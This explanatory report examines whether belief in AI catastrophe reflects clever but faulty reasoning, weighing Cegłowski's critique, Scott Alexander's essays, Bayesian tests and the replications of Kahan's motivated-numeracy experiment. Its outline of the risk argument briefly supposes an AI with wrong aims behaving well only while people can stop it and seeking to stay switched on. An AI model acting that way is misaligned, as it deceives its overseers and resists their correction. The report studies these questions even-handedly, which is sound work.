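# Can clever reasoning explain belief in AI risk, and how would we tell?

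## The claim, and what would count as a test of it

Since the 2000s, a growing number of researchers and writers have argued that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. Critics mostly dispute the premises of this argument, but some also criticize its appeal. They say the argument spreads because it attracts intelligent people, who enjoy long chains of abstract reasoning and can defend whatever conclusion they reach, and not because it is sound. This report calls that explanation the cleverness claim.

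The cleverness claim is about psychology, so parts of it can be measured. It matters most to people who cannot judge the technical case themselves and have to decide how much weight to give clever believers' opinions. If skill at argument can lead the worried (people who put a substantial probability on AI catastrophe this century) to a conclusion they have no good grounds for, it can do the same to the skeptical, who put a very low probability on such a catastrophe.

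### Cegłowski's charge

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the claim in a conference talk in Zagreb in October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". The talk criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, about machines far more intelligent than any human. Cegłowski raised several technical objections to the book, but he was at least as interested in the people who found it convincing. He said many of them are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue you. He wondered whether their arguments are right, or whether very smart people are just vulnerable to "religious conversion about AI risk" and then unusually good at converting others.

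Cegłowski asked his audience to suppose that people in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity has to prepare. You can take the inside view, which means judging the claim by the content of the arguments. You ask how they learned about the UFO and why they think it is coming, and after an hour you are utterly persuaded. Or you can take the outside view, which means judging the claim by its form and context, and by the record of similar claims and claimants. These people wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Based on all your experience, you conclude that they are a cult, even though you can't refute their arguments.

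Cegłowski then applied the outside view to AI. He said believers expect a being with the attributes of God, which will be either benevolent or the Devil. They feel they must act at once, and they need money. He counted four ways superintelligence is supposed to offer immortality. To believers, the stakes, trillions of future lives, are so large that no other work seems worth doing. He also called the subject "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about but could not be tested by experiment with the technology of 2016.

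This is some evidence, but its weight depends on which past cases we compare AI with. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) gives examples on both sides. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and cites dangers that people minimized or ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The reviewer answers with predicted disasters that never came, namely Malthus's population collapse, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's own past claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but concedes that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. The outside view, which estimates a risk from the record of similar cases, gives a low probability if AI is grouped with prophecies of doom and a higher one if it is grouped with the hazards of new industries.

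### Epistemic learned helplessness

Cegłowski admitted that he could be persuaded too. In his twenties, he listened to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He recognized the experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by Scott Alexander, a doctor who blogs about reasoning.

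When Alexander was young, he read pseudohistory, especially Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient chronology and thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky's arguments seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all had seemingly insurmountable evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since all of these arguments had convinced him and some had to be wrong, he concluded that his feeling of conviction was worthless in this field. He now sides with archaeology professors. When somebody offers him a brilliant argument about the Early Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind, a policy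 known as epistemic learned helplessness.

In the essay, Alexander also suggests why intelligence might be a weakness. Most people have lost enough arguments to know that losing one proves little, so they refuse to be talked into beliefs that sound weird. A very smart engineer may never have met an argument above his own level, and so never learned this defense. When he hears a good case for something terrible, he accepts it. This is close to a mechanism for the cleverness claim, three years before Cegłowski's talk. But it is a conjecture, which Alexander supports with anecdotes and a half-remembered study that found terrorists are disproportionately well-off and educated, many of them engineers.

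Cegłowski's talk leaves out two of Alexander's qualifications. First, Alexander says he is helpless only against notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and that he trusts his own reason in most other cases. Cegłowski, by contrast, was advising a room of people who build software to resist an argument about computers. Second, Alexander thinks that people without the defense are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that a belief everyone treats as beyond question is wrong and get others to consider the possibility. On his account, the same trait produces both cranks and early discoverers, so finding it in someone does not show which they are.

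One of the first readers to comment thought he had given up too early, and used AI as the example. This reader had been confused about claims for strong AI, but had read papers and textbooks, questioned friends who did AI research, and reached a good enough working understanding. Another reader replied that people with science doctorates can sound just as self-aware while believing that global warming is a hoax. The underlying disagreement is about how well a careful outsider can tell good arguments from bad ones in a given field.

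Alexander himself worries about AI risk. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), on his present blog, Astral Codex Ten, he put the risk at about 33% and admitted that his estimate changed more than he could justify. *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), on the same blog, defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, whether partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or engineered plague along the way. Together that makes 44%, though only part of it is AI catastrophe in the strict sense. He is drawn to the argument of his old essay here too, but deferring to experts was easier on the Bronze Age, because the archaeologists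 agreed. On AI, he says he knows that he is ignorant but cannot defer to anyone, because most specialists in AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) are on one side, and common sense and most other AI experts are on the other.

### The argument in outline

The argument that has divided these people runs roughly as follows. AI systems may come to exceed human beings at most intellectual work, including strategy, persuasion and engineering, and may speed up their own improvement. Greater ability does not guarantee good aims. Developers shape a system's aims through training, but they cannot yet verify exactly which aims the training has produced. Whatever those aims are, staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually help to achieve them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that act on their own and to give them more responsibility.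 A system with the wrong aims might then behave well only while people could stop it. Skeptics contest each step. They point out, for instance, that current language models are mostly friendly and seem to know what humans value, that gradual progress may expose faults while they are still small, and that moderately capable AIs could help people control later, stronger ones.

Several of these steps are among the five propositions that *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists as cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main dispute. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, and it holds about the strongest form of the conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development. Others accept much of the reasoning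 but reach different conclusions. In 2023 Alexander collected estimates of the risk from concerned people, ranging from 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to above 90% (Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI).

### Selection, persuasion, error

The cleverness claim combines three claims. The selection claim is that people who believe in AI catastrophe are unusually intelligent. The persuasion claim is that the arguments convince them because the arguments are clever. The error claim is that the resulting belief is unjustified. Cegłowski's question about freakishly smart believers covers all three in a couple of sentences, so a reader can easily take evidence for selection as evidence for error.

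If a survey found that people worried about AI risk are cleverer than average, that would not show that clever arguments persuaded them. They might work in software and have heard about the issue before other people, or they might have followed their friends. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, a forecaster's account of unease with very high estimates, Sempere (2023) remarks that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimate of the risk, and suspects social pressure. If social pressure explains their belief, the cleverness of the arguments had little to do with it.

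People can also be persuaded by clever arguments and be right. Most people who accept a hard theorem do so because an ingenious proof convinced them, and they are right to. How reliable such persuasion is depends on the setting. The philosopher Dutilh Novaes (2023) has defended the view that exchanging arguments improves beliefs, but only under conditions that ensure good faith, such as those in a community of mathematicians. The debate about AI catastrophe meets those conditions less well, because the parties have no shared standard of proof for its main propositions, many of them have careers tied to one side, and they conduct much of it on social media. So the step from "clever arguments persuaded them" to "they are mistaken" is not absurd, but it needs separate evidence.

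An unjustified belief in AI risk may still be true, just as a guess may be. The worry may also be justified even if the degree of confidence is not. Sempere thinks that probabilities of 70 or 80% for AI catastrophe within our lifetimes are probably incorrect, but he still puts the chance of doom at around 10%, which most people would find alarming in any other context.

A clever person can also go wrong here in two quite different ways. One is to be overpowered by a better arguer, as happened to Alexander, who had no stake in Velikovsky's being right. The other is motivated reasoning, which is steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion for the sake of comfort, status, money or loyalty. It often works through rationalization, which means building reasons for a conclusion that one holds on other grounds. Cegłowski had this in mind as well when he said that belief in superintelligence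 lets committed atheists "rationalize their way into the comforts of faith".

Cognitive sophistication should affect the two failures differently. Psychologists use the term to mean skill and habit in careful reasoning, as measured by tests of numeracy, reflection or intelligence. More of it should help someone who loses arguments to charlatans. It might make someone who rationalizes do worse, because they can argue more skillfully for what they already want to believe. "Smart people fall for it" could mean either failure, and evidence of one doesn't establish the other.

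### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it. MIRI illustrates it with two clowns, one who says that 2+2=4 and one who says that 2+2=5. The objection "you're a clown" applies equally to both, whereas "what you said implies 0=1" works only against the one who is wrong. MIRI makes the same complaint about betting on the historical pattern that people who think they can fly are deluded, which is usually a good bet but fails for the Wright brothers.

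Cegłowski's opening story supports testing an idea by analyzing it more than it supports his conclusion. In 1945, somebody at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. This was an apocalyptic idea that very clever people had about an untried technology. The physicists dealt with it by analyzing the reaction, not the religious instincts of the people who raised it, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski would reply that the laws of nuclear reactions were well understood and the laws of intelligence are not, which is a fair explanation of why the dispute about AI has lasted so long. But the lack of a calculation leaves the question open, and doesn't show that the people who raised it were acting on faith.

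Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. Philosophers call an argument against a belief based on its origin a debunking argument. It works when the process that produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. If a broken thermometer always reads 20 degrees, its reading is no reason to think it is 20 degrees outside, though it may be. A debunking argument can remove support for a belief in this way, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

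The economist Philip Trammell has described the most worked-out candidate for such a process, a filter that *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) applies to AI risk. People hear a round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find the arguments weak leave, those who find them strong stay for the next round, and the process repeats. How strong an argument seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth are believers.

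To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the case has ten steps, and each listener has a 10% chance of rejecting each step and walking away. About 35 listeners in 100 accept the whole case. Only 39 hear the tenth step, and nine in ten of those accept it. The believers can truthfully report that nearly everyone who has heard all the arguments agrees with them. They can also say of any skeptic that most people who considered her particular objection found it unconvincing. Now suppose the case is weaker, and listeners reject each step 15% of the time. Believers fall to 20 in 100, but agreement among those who hear the tenth step falls only from 90% to 85%. Agreement among people who stayed to the end is therefore weak evidence of the case's quality. The share of all listeners who end up convinced is much better evidence, but measuring it requires choosing listeners without regard to their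 sympathies and having them all hear every step.

A related filter affects which arguments get made. Sempere thinks that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for AI risk, and that no community has spent comparable effort on the other side because people who find the idea silly work on something else. In a discussion that Sempere quotes, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety compares this to Christian apologetics, where the professionals can always rebut an amateur's objections. The forecaster adds that defenders of evolution had a similar stock of rebuttals to creationists, and they were right. The filter still weakens the inference from "the merits clearly favor my team" to "my team is right", since people on nearly every team have that impression of the merits.

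The same test applies to skeptics. A person who practices epistemic learned helplessness about AI will stay skeptical whether or not the danger is real, so their skepticism is only as good as the consensus it rests on. An engineer whose salary depends on building AI systems has a reason to believe they are safe, regardless of whether they are. The Guardian tells readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to watch for their own motivated reasoning, and hardly anyone wants the book's conclusion to be true.

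### Measuring the strength of a test

What would help, then, is an observation that comes out differently depending on what lies behind the belief. A diagnostic test is an observation that is more likely if a belief rests on sound reasoning than if it rests on rationalization, or the reverse. The likelihood ratio measures its strength:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the observation if the belief rests on sound reasoning) ÷ (chance of the same observation if it rests on rationalization)

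By Bayes' rule, you multiply your earlier odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio to get your new odds.

Some brilliant people believe in AI catastrophe. If the belief rests on sound reasoning, we would expect to find such people, with a probability of, say, 90%. We would expect them with the same probability if it rests on rationalization of the kind Cegłowski describes, because on his account the idea attracts brilliant people. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so their existence doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Neither the worried nor the skeptical can cite these people as evidence of sound reasoning or of rationalization.

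If a result has a 60% chance of appearing under sound reasoning and a 30% chance under rationalization, seeing it should double the odds in favor of sound reasoning. Someone who began with even odds should move to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Someone who began at 1 to 4 should move to 1 to 2, from 20% to about 33%, and would still think rationalization more likely. If the result doesn't appear, which has a 40% chance under sound reasoning and a 70% chance under rationalization, even odds should become 4 to 7, or about 36%. A proper test has possible results that would count against each side, so a critic who would take high intelligence among believers as a sign that they were seduced by clever arguments, and low intelligence as a sign that they were foolish, has no test.

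Alexander made the same calculation about Velikovsky. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds. MIRI starts from the same principle, that useful arguments are "more likely to work in worlds where the conclusion is true". But it recommends wading into the details, because once you have heard someone's reasons you need not care much whether they looked like a crank. That is good advice only for a listener whose sense of conviction tracks the truth at least somewhat, so it was bad advice for Alexander when he read the pseudohistorians. The disagreement between the inside view and the outside view is therefore partly about how much better than chance a given listener is at telling sound arguments about AI from unsound ones, which nobody in the exchange measured.

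Ratios can be near 1 where one would not expect it. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from general optimism about AI to extreme concern, and explains topic by topic what the earlier beliefs were, why they seemed right, and what changed them. The account does not read like a religious conversion, but a skilled rationalizer could write one just as orderly, so its orderliness should move a reader only slightly. Better tests use evidence that a person cannot so easily arrange, such as dated forecasts.

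Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the results are independent, and three surveys of the same online community are closer to one survey than to three. The odds are also only about how people came to believe in AI risk. Finding that worried people had rationalized their belief would remove one reason to trust them, but the chance of AI catastrophe would still depend on whatever other evidence there is.

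Eight bodies of evidence offer something to test, and each bears on the skeptical as well as the worried:

- A psychology experiment on numeracy, with its replications, tests whether skilled reasoners bend evidence toward their own side more than unskilled ones do.
- Surveys of the public, students and AI researchers test whether worry about AI goes with intelligence or expertise in the first place.
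- Two persuasion experiments test how far people's beliefs move when researchers put the arguments in front of them.
- The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument about power-seeking AI tests whether the case survives once someone has written down every premise and given it a probability.
- A forecasting tournament tests whether the worried or the skeptical better predicted events that have since taken place.
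- Eight weeks of structured debate test whether the two sides can find cruxes, and whether either gives ground to the other's best arguments.
- The record up to 2026 tests what both sides said in the 2010s about how AI would develop.
- The dispute over the 2026 calls to slow AI tests whether people's stated beliefs follow their interests or run against them.

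## Do better reasoners rationalize more? The numeracy experiment and its replications

If intelligent people are better at defending what they already want to believe, skill at reasoning could leave them further from the truth on the questions they care about most. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), who reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that Americans who were good with numbers read data on gun control in a more partisan way than those who were bad with them. Larger studies since then have mostly failed to find this difference, although most have found that people lean toward their own side.

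### The same numbers under two labels

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, ran the experiment with three colleagues in the spring of 2013. They recruited 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov, asked about their politics, and gave them a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then read about one invented study. In one version, researchers had tested a new skin cream, with these results:

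| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. The right answer is that they were more likely to get worse. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who did not (83.6%). Participants had to compare proportions because more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two tempting shortcuts would give the wrong answer. The cream seems to work if you compare the 223 users who got better with only the 75 users who got worse, or with only the 107 non-users who got better.

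Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of gun control. The rows stood for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns for cities where crime had gone down or up. For both topics, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer. This let them compare how well people read identical numbers when the right answer suited their politics and when it did not.

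The problem was hard enough that 59% of participants overall got it wrong, which is worse than chance. On the skin cream version, liberals and conservatives did about equally well, and numeracy helped, though mostly at the top of the scale. Only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, against 75% of roughly the top tenth. On the gun control version, even the top tenth managed only 57%. Liberal Democrats tended to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when the data showed that it increased crime.

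The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who scored three on the numeracy test with people who scored seven. Low scorers were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it did not. For high scorers, the gap was 45 points. When the right answer suited their side, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to find it, by 21 points among conservatives and 32 among liberals. When it did not, their advantage was only 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

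To explain the pattern, Kahan and colleagues propose that everyone first takes a quick look at the big number and accepts the answer it suggests if they like it. People who dislike that answer look harder, but only the numerate can work out that it is wrong. Numeracy therefore helps partisans correct a mistake only when they dislike the wrong answer. The researchers think reasoning this way is rational for the individual, because one citizen's opinion on gun control has no effect on crime, but disagreeing with friends about it could end friendships.

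In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue that the mechanism involves plenty of motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning in Kahan's own sense of the term. On Kahan's account, numerate partisans' calculations are sound, and politics only affects whether they do them. Stopping early because you like the answer still counts as motivated reasoning if the term only means that a wish steers the reasoning. But it is hard to detect, because someone who checks only the evidence against their own view can be careful and honest at every step and still end up with a lopsided set of beliefs.

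The result was also less certain than its fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so it could plausibly have been as small as 4. Numeracy made most of its difference near the top of the scale, and the top tenth of the sample was only about 110 people, or about 14 for each combination of the four problem versions and two political sides. The model used everyone's answers, but a finding this surprising still needed to be replicated.

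### An early failure and Kahan's reply

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported the first well-known repeat, a much smaller study, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. They found that people reasoned in a motivated way, but that more numerate people did so no more than others, and they wrote in the abstract that they had failed to replicate Kahan's effect. Kahan objected by email that their study was too small and too different to show this. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, includes the exchange. Sloman first agreed that they had not failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's, then wrote that he was not taking back the claim. Ballarini, the lead author, thought they should have used another word. Gelman sided with Kahan.

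The psychologist Mark Brandt explained the problem in *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's website. Ballarini and Sloman had tested 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative, and had then dropped some for procedural reasons. They had given each student several problems, which helps in comparing one problem with another. It does little to show how more numerate people differ from less numerate people, or liberals from conservatives, because that requires many people of each kind. Brandt concluded that the study provided little evidence for or against Kahan's effect. He was more interested in another of its findings, that more numerate participants were more likely to change their answers when shown competing interpretations of the data.

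Kahan and Peters also wrote a formal reply. According to its abstract on the *Browse Papers* page of Kahan's Cultural Cognition project website, they criticized Ballarini and Sloman's small study for lacking statistical power and presented their own successful replication with 1,596 participants. Their criticism was right about that study, but it came before most of the large independent tests.

### The larger tests

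The literature is confusing partly because people use "replication" for two different results. One is that politics biases how people read a table. The other is that this bias is greater among more numerate people, which was the surprising result in Kahan's experiment and the one that matters for the cleverness claim.

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) gave 746 people, most of them British, a table about either the skin cream or the effect of a stricter border policy on radicalization. Answers about the policy leaned toward participants' own politics, but this bias was no greater among more numerate participants, with P values of 0.72 and 0.87 on the two scales of political outlook. (A P value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, so these values are far from indicating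 one.) The test was not strong. The researchers could afford less than half of the 1,600 participants they had planned, and the average score on their numeracy test was 5.4 out of 7, so it did little to separate good reasoners from very good ones.

Connor and colleagues reported reproducing the "motivated numeracy effect", but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count that study as a failed replication. Connor and colleagues also named four earlier successful replications, including Kahan and Peters's own. Stagnaro and colleagues count only one success by an independent team, an Australian study of climate change, along with six failures and three mixed results.

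One of the results they call mixed came from a 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues, which had 3,000 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that Persson's team found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen the effect of ideology. In their own replication with 1,000 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, Yu and Opfer also found no significant sign that numeracy amplified political bias (P = 0.234).

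Stagnaro and colleagues ran the strongest test. Kahan and Peters had suggested that replications might fail because they used small samples of easily recruited volunteers, so Stagnaro's team used AmeriSpeak, a panel designed to represent the American population. They first checked with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. In January 2022, they gave 2,355 people a table that used Kahan's original numbers and was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

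Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics (P < 0.001), so the bias was real. More numerate participants also did better. If Kahan is right that skilled people use their skill selectively, numeracy should help clearly more when the right answer is welcome than when it is unwelcome. Stagnaro and colleagues estimated this difference, the interaction, at 0.002 (P = 0.94). Each step up the numeracy scale raised the chance of a right answer by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and by 11.0 points when it was not.

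The finding also did not replicate on gun control, Kahan's own topic. The less numerate half of participants did 19.2 points better when the answer suited them (P = 0.001), while the more numerate half did only 1.9 points better (P = 0.806). This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the interaction was not significant (P = 0.089). The results resembled Kahan's only on taxation, where the interaction was also not significant (P = 0.069). With about 470 people per topic, neither result is strong evidence.

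More recent work in Britain supports a weaker version of the idea, that a charged topic may keep skilled people from using all of their skill even if it does not make them more partisan than everyone else. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism in German towns. In their first experiment, participants' ideology biased their answers, and numeracy did not increase the bias. But highly numerate participants were right 88.5% of the time about the skin cream and only 68.3% of the time about the prayer rooms. The least numerate did poorly on both, at 40.8% and 47.0%. Kahan's top tenth had also done worse on gun control than on the skin cream.

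Even the ordinary bias toward one's own side does not appear on every topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans.

In 2024, Yu and Opfer were still calling for a meta-analysis of these studies. Until there is a good one, the large representative sample deserves the most weight. It suggests that people have a modest bias toward their own side, and that numeracy neither removes it nor makes it worse. Kahan's effect may still exist on some topics or among some groups, but it is no longer safe to cite it as a general fact about intelligent people.

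### When a prior belief looks like a motive

The original experiment has a further problem, which would remain even if every replication had succeeded. People in different parties differ in their beliefs about the facts as well as in their wishes. A participant who does better when the table suits their politics may be protecting their identity, or may have found the other result surprising. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this objection in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021).

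Prior beliefs reasonably affect how much we trust new evidence. Suppose two people read a study about a claim, H. Before reading it, both think the study is 80% likely to be reliable, and that reliable studies reach the right answer 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. One person, the believer, thinks H is 90% likely to be true, while the other, the doubter, thinks it is 10% likely. The study reports that H is false.

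The believer asks how likely this report was. If the study is reliable, it would report "not H" either by making a mistake when H is true or by being right when H is false:

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

If the study is unreliable, the chance is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the believer's new estimate that the study is reliable is:

(0.8 × 0.18) ÷ (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.144 ÷ 0.244 = 59%

For the doubter, a reliable study had a much better chance of reporting "not H":

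(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82

(0.8 × 0.82) ÷ (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.656 ÷ 0.756 = 87%

Neither person wants H to be true or false, and both have followed the rules of probability exactly. But it would look to an observer as if they had each judged the same study by whether they liked its conclusion.

The calculation also suggests a way to tell them apart from people with a motive. Although the believer trusts the study less, they should still move toward its conclusion, from 90% sure of H to 66%. The doubter should go from 10% to about 2%. In both cases, the odds of H fall by a factor of about 4.6. A believer who dismisses the study and stays 90% sure isn't updating this way. So people's opinion of the evidence is a poor test of motivated reasoning, and how far their beliefs move is a better one. Even that test is imperfect, because the believer may have reached the initial 90%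 by wishful thinking.

Kahan's participants had an easier job than the two people in this example, since they only had to say what the table showed. Prior beliefs shouldn't change the right answer, but they can affect whether you check yours. If the bill for two coffees comes to $9, you pay it, but if it comes to $90, you check the addition. Only people who can add will then find the mistake, and Kahan and colleagues reported the same pattern.

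Kahan and colleagues' own data contain a hint of this. Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the gun ban had increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this difference. They suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban not to work, which would be an effect of prior belief.

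Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran three studies that measured people's prior factual beliefs as well as their politics. Political identity still affected reasoning after they controlled for those beliefs, but they found no evidence that cognitive sophistication magnified this effect. They did find fairly consistent evidence that sophistication magnified the effect of prior beliefs.

Yu and Opfer found something similar when they reanalyzed their data. They had asked participants beforehand what they expected the gun ban or the skin cream to do. The more numerate participants were, the more their accuracy depended on whether the table agreed with their expectations (P < 0.001). This was true even for the cream, an invented product that participants' friends could not have had opinions about. Yu and Opfer suggest that numerate people may simply be overconfident. But they had not planned this analysis.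 Also, when the right answer was "decrease", more numerate participants did worse on both topics, which neither Kahan's theory nor the prior-belief objection predicts.

Stagnaro and colleagues checked the same possibility in their larger sample. People were 6.1 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior beliefs (P = 0.014), but numeracy did not strengthen this effect either (P = 0.801). Allowing for prior beliefs reduced the effect of politics only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs, at least as measured by a short questionnaire, therefore do not seem to explain all of the bias toward one's own side.

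### Educated disagreement and the bias blind spot

Surveys seem at first to support Kahan. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs...*, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) analyzed a large national survey of Americans. Political and religious identity predicted people's views on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, and political identity predicted their views on climate change. On all four topics, these divisions were wider among people with more education and scientific knowledge. Drummond and Fischhoff found little polarization on nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

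This is good evidence that education does not bring people together on topics that already divide them, but much weaker evidence that educated people rationalize. They follow politics more closely, so they may know better what their side thinks. They may also have read more, from sources they have reason to trust, and the example of the believer and the doubter shows how people with different starting points can stay far apart without any motive to reach a particular answer. We cannot separate these explanations by asking people only once what they believe. Experiments that give everyone the same table can separate them better, and the best evidence from those experiments is that skill makes people more accurate whether or not they like the answer.

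Even if skilled reasoners don't rationalize more than others, they may not be any better at noticing when they do. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to think that other people are more biased than you are. They described well-known reasoning errors to participants, who judged how likely they and other people were to make them. Participants generally thought that others were more prone to the errors. People with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger.

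West and colleagues also gave participants problems that produce these errors, and people without a blind spot avoided them no better than people with one. This suggests that the blind spot is not just clever people correctly judging that they make fewer mistakes. So when someone sincerely reports that they searched their own reasoning for bias and found none, we learn very little, because a careful thinker and a skilled rationalizer are about equally likely to say so.

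### What this predicts about AI

Even if Kahan was right that skill amplifies bias, his result would not support the cleverness claim as Cegłowski put it. In the experiment, greater numeracy pushed Democrats and Republicans apart rather than drawing them toward one conclusion. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the most skilled reasoners, whether worried or skeptical, will be especially good at finding flaws in evidence against their own view. A critic who uses motivated numeracy to discount a brilliant person's fear of AI therefore has to discount a brilliant skeptic's confidence by as much.

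If skill amplifies bias, more skilled reasoners should hold views further from the middle, but skill should not predict which side they are on. If clever people are especially vulnerable to arguments for catastrophe, more skilled reasoners should be more worried. We can look for this difference in surveys of who is worried about AI.

If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, as seems more likely, we should expect some bias from both the worried and the skeptical, and correct for it by about the same amount however clever they are. We should still expect the better reasoners in each camp to read the evidence more accurately. That is a reason to listen to the most capable people on each side rather than dismiss them as "too smart for their own good".

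Interpreting a table of four numbers is very different from judging the dispute about AI, however. The table problem has one right answer, takes a minute or two, and involves nobody trying to persuade you. It can test whether skilled people bend evidence toward their own side, but not whether they might be wrongly persuaded by a better arguer, as Scott Alexander was by Velikovsky. The participants were also members of the general public, whereas many of the people who argue about AI for a living would get nearly every question on a numeracy test right. We can't tell from these samples whether bias starts to grow again at that level.

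The social stakes also differ. Kahan and colleagues stress that identity distorts reasoning only on the few factual questions that have become signs of group membership. AI catastrophe became such a question for most of the public only recently, if it has at all. But it may matter more to a researcher whose friends and salary all come from one camp than gun control does to the average voter. Social pressure can push toward worry, as Sempere suspected it does in the San Francisco Bay Area, or toward skepticism, as it might at a company racing to build AI systems.

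None of the replications described here was about AI, but the method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could label the table as a trial of a method for making AI systems behave honestly, reverse the columns for half of the participants, and give it to worried and skeptical people of varying skill. They should also ask participants beforehand what they expect the trial to show, and afterwards how much the result changed their minds. If skill amplifies bias, the best reasoners in both camps would notice that the quick answer was wrong mainly when it contradicted their own view.

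## Who is worried? Surveys of the public, students and AI researchers

If arguments for AI catastrophe appeal especially to intelligent people, worry should be more common among students at elite universities than among the general public, and more common still among AI researchers. Surveys mostly show the opposite. In a 2025 poll, more than half of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Students at some of the most selective universities in the United States and China have seemed less worried than the American public, and in 2023 the typical AI researcher gave AI catastrophe a lower probability than the typical American did. People who work on AI safety are much more worried than AI researchers in general, but worry is an obvious reason to choose that work.

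These comparisons use education and profession as stand-ins for intelligence, and they are rough ones.

### One sentence, four audiences

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pollsters have since asked very different groups whether they agree with the same sentence, so we can compare their answers.

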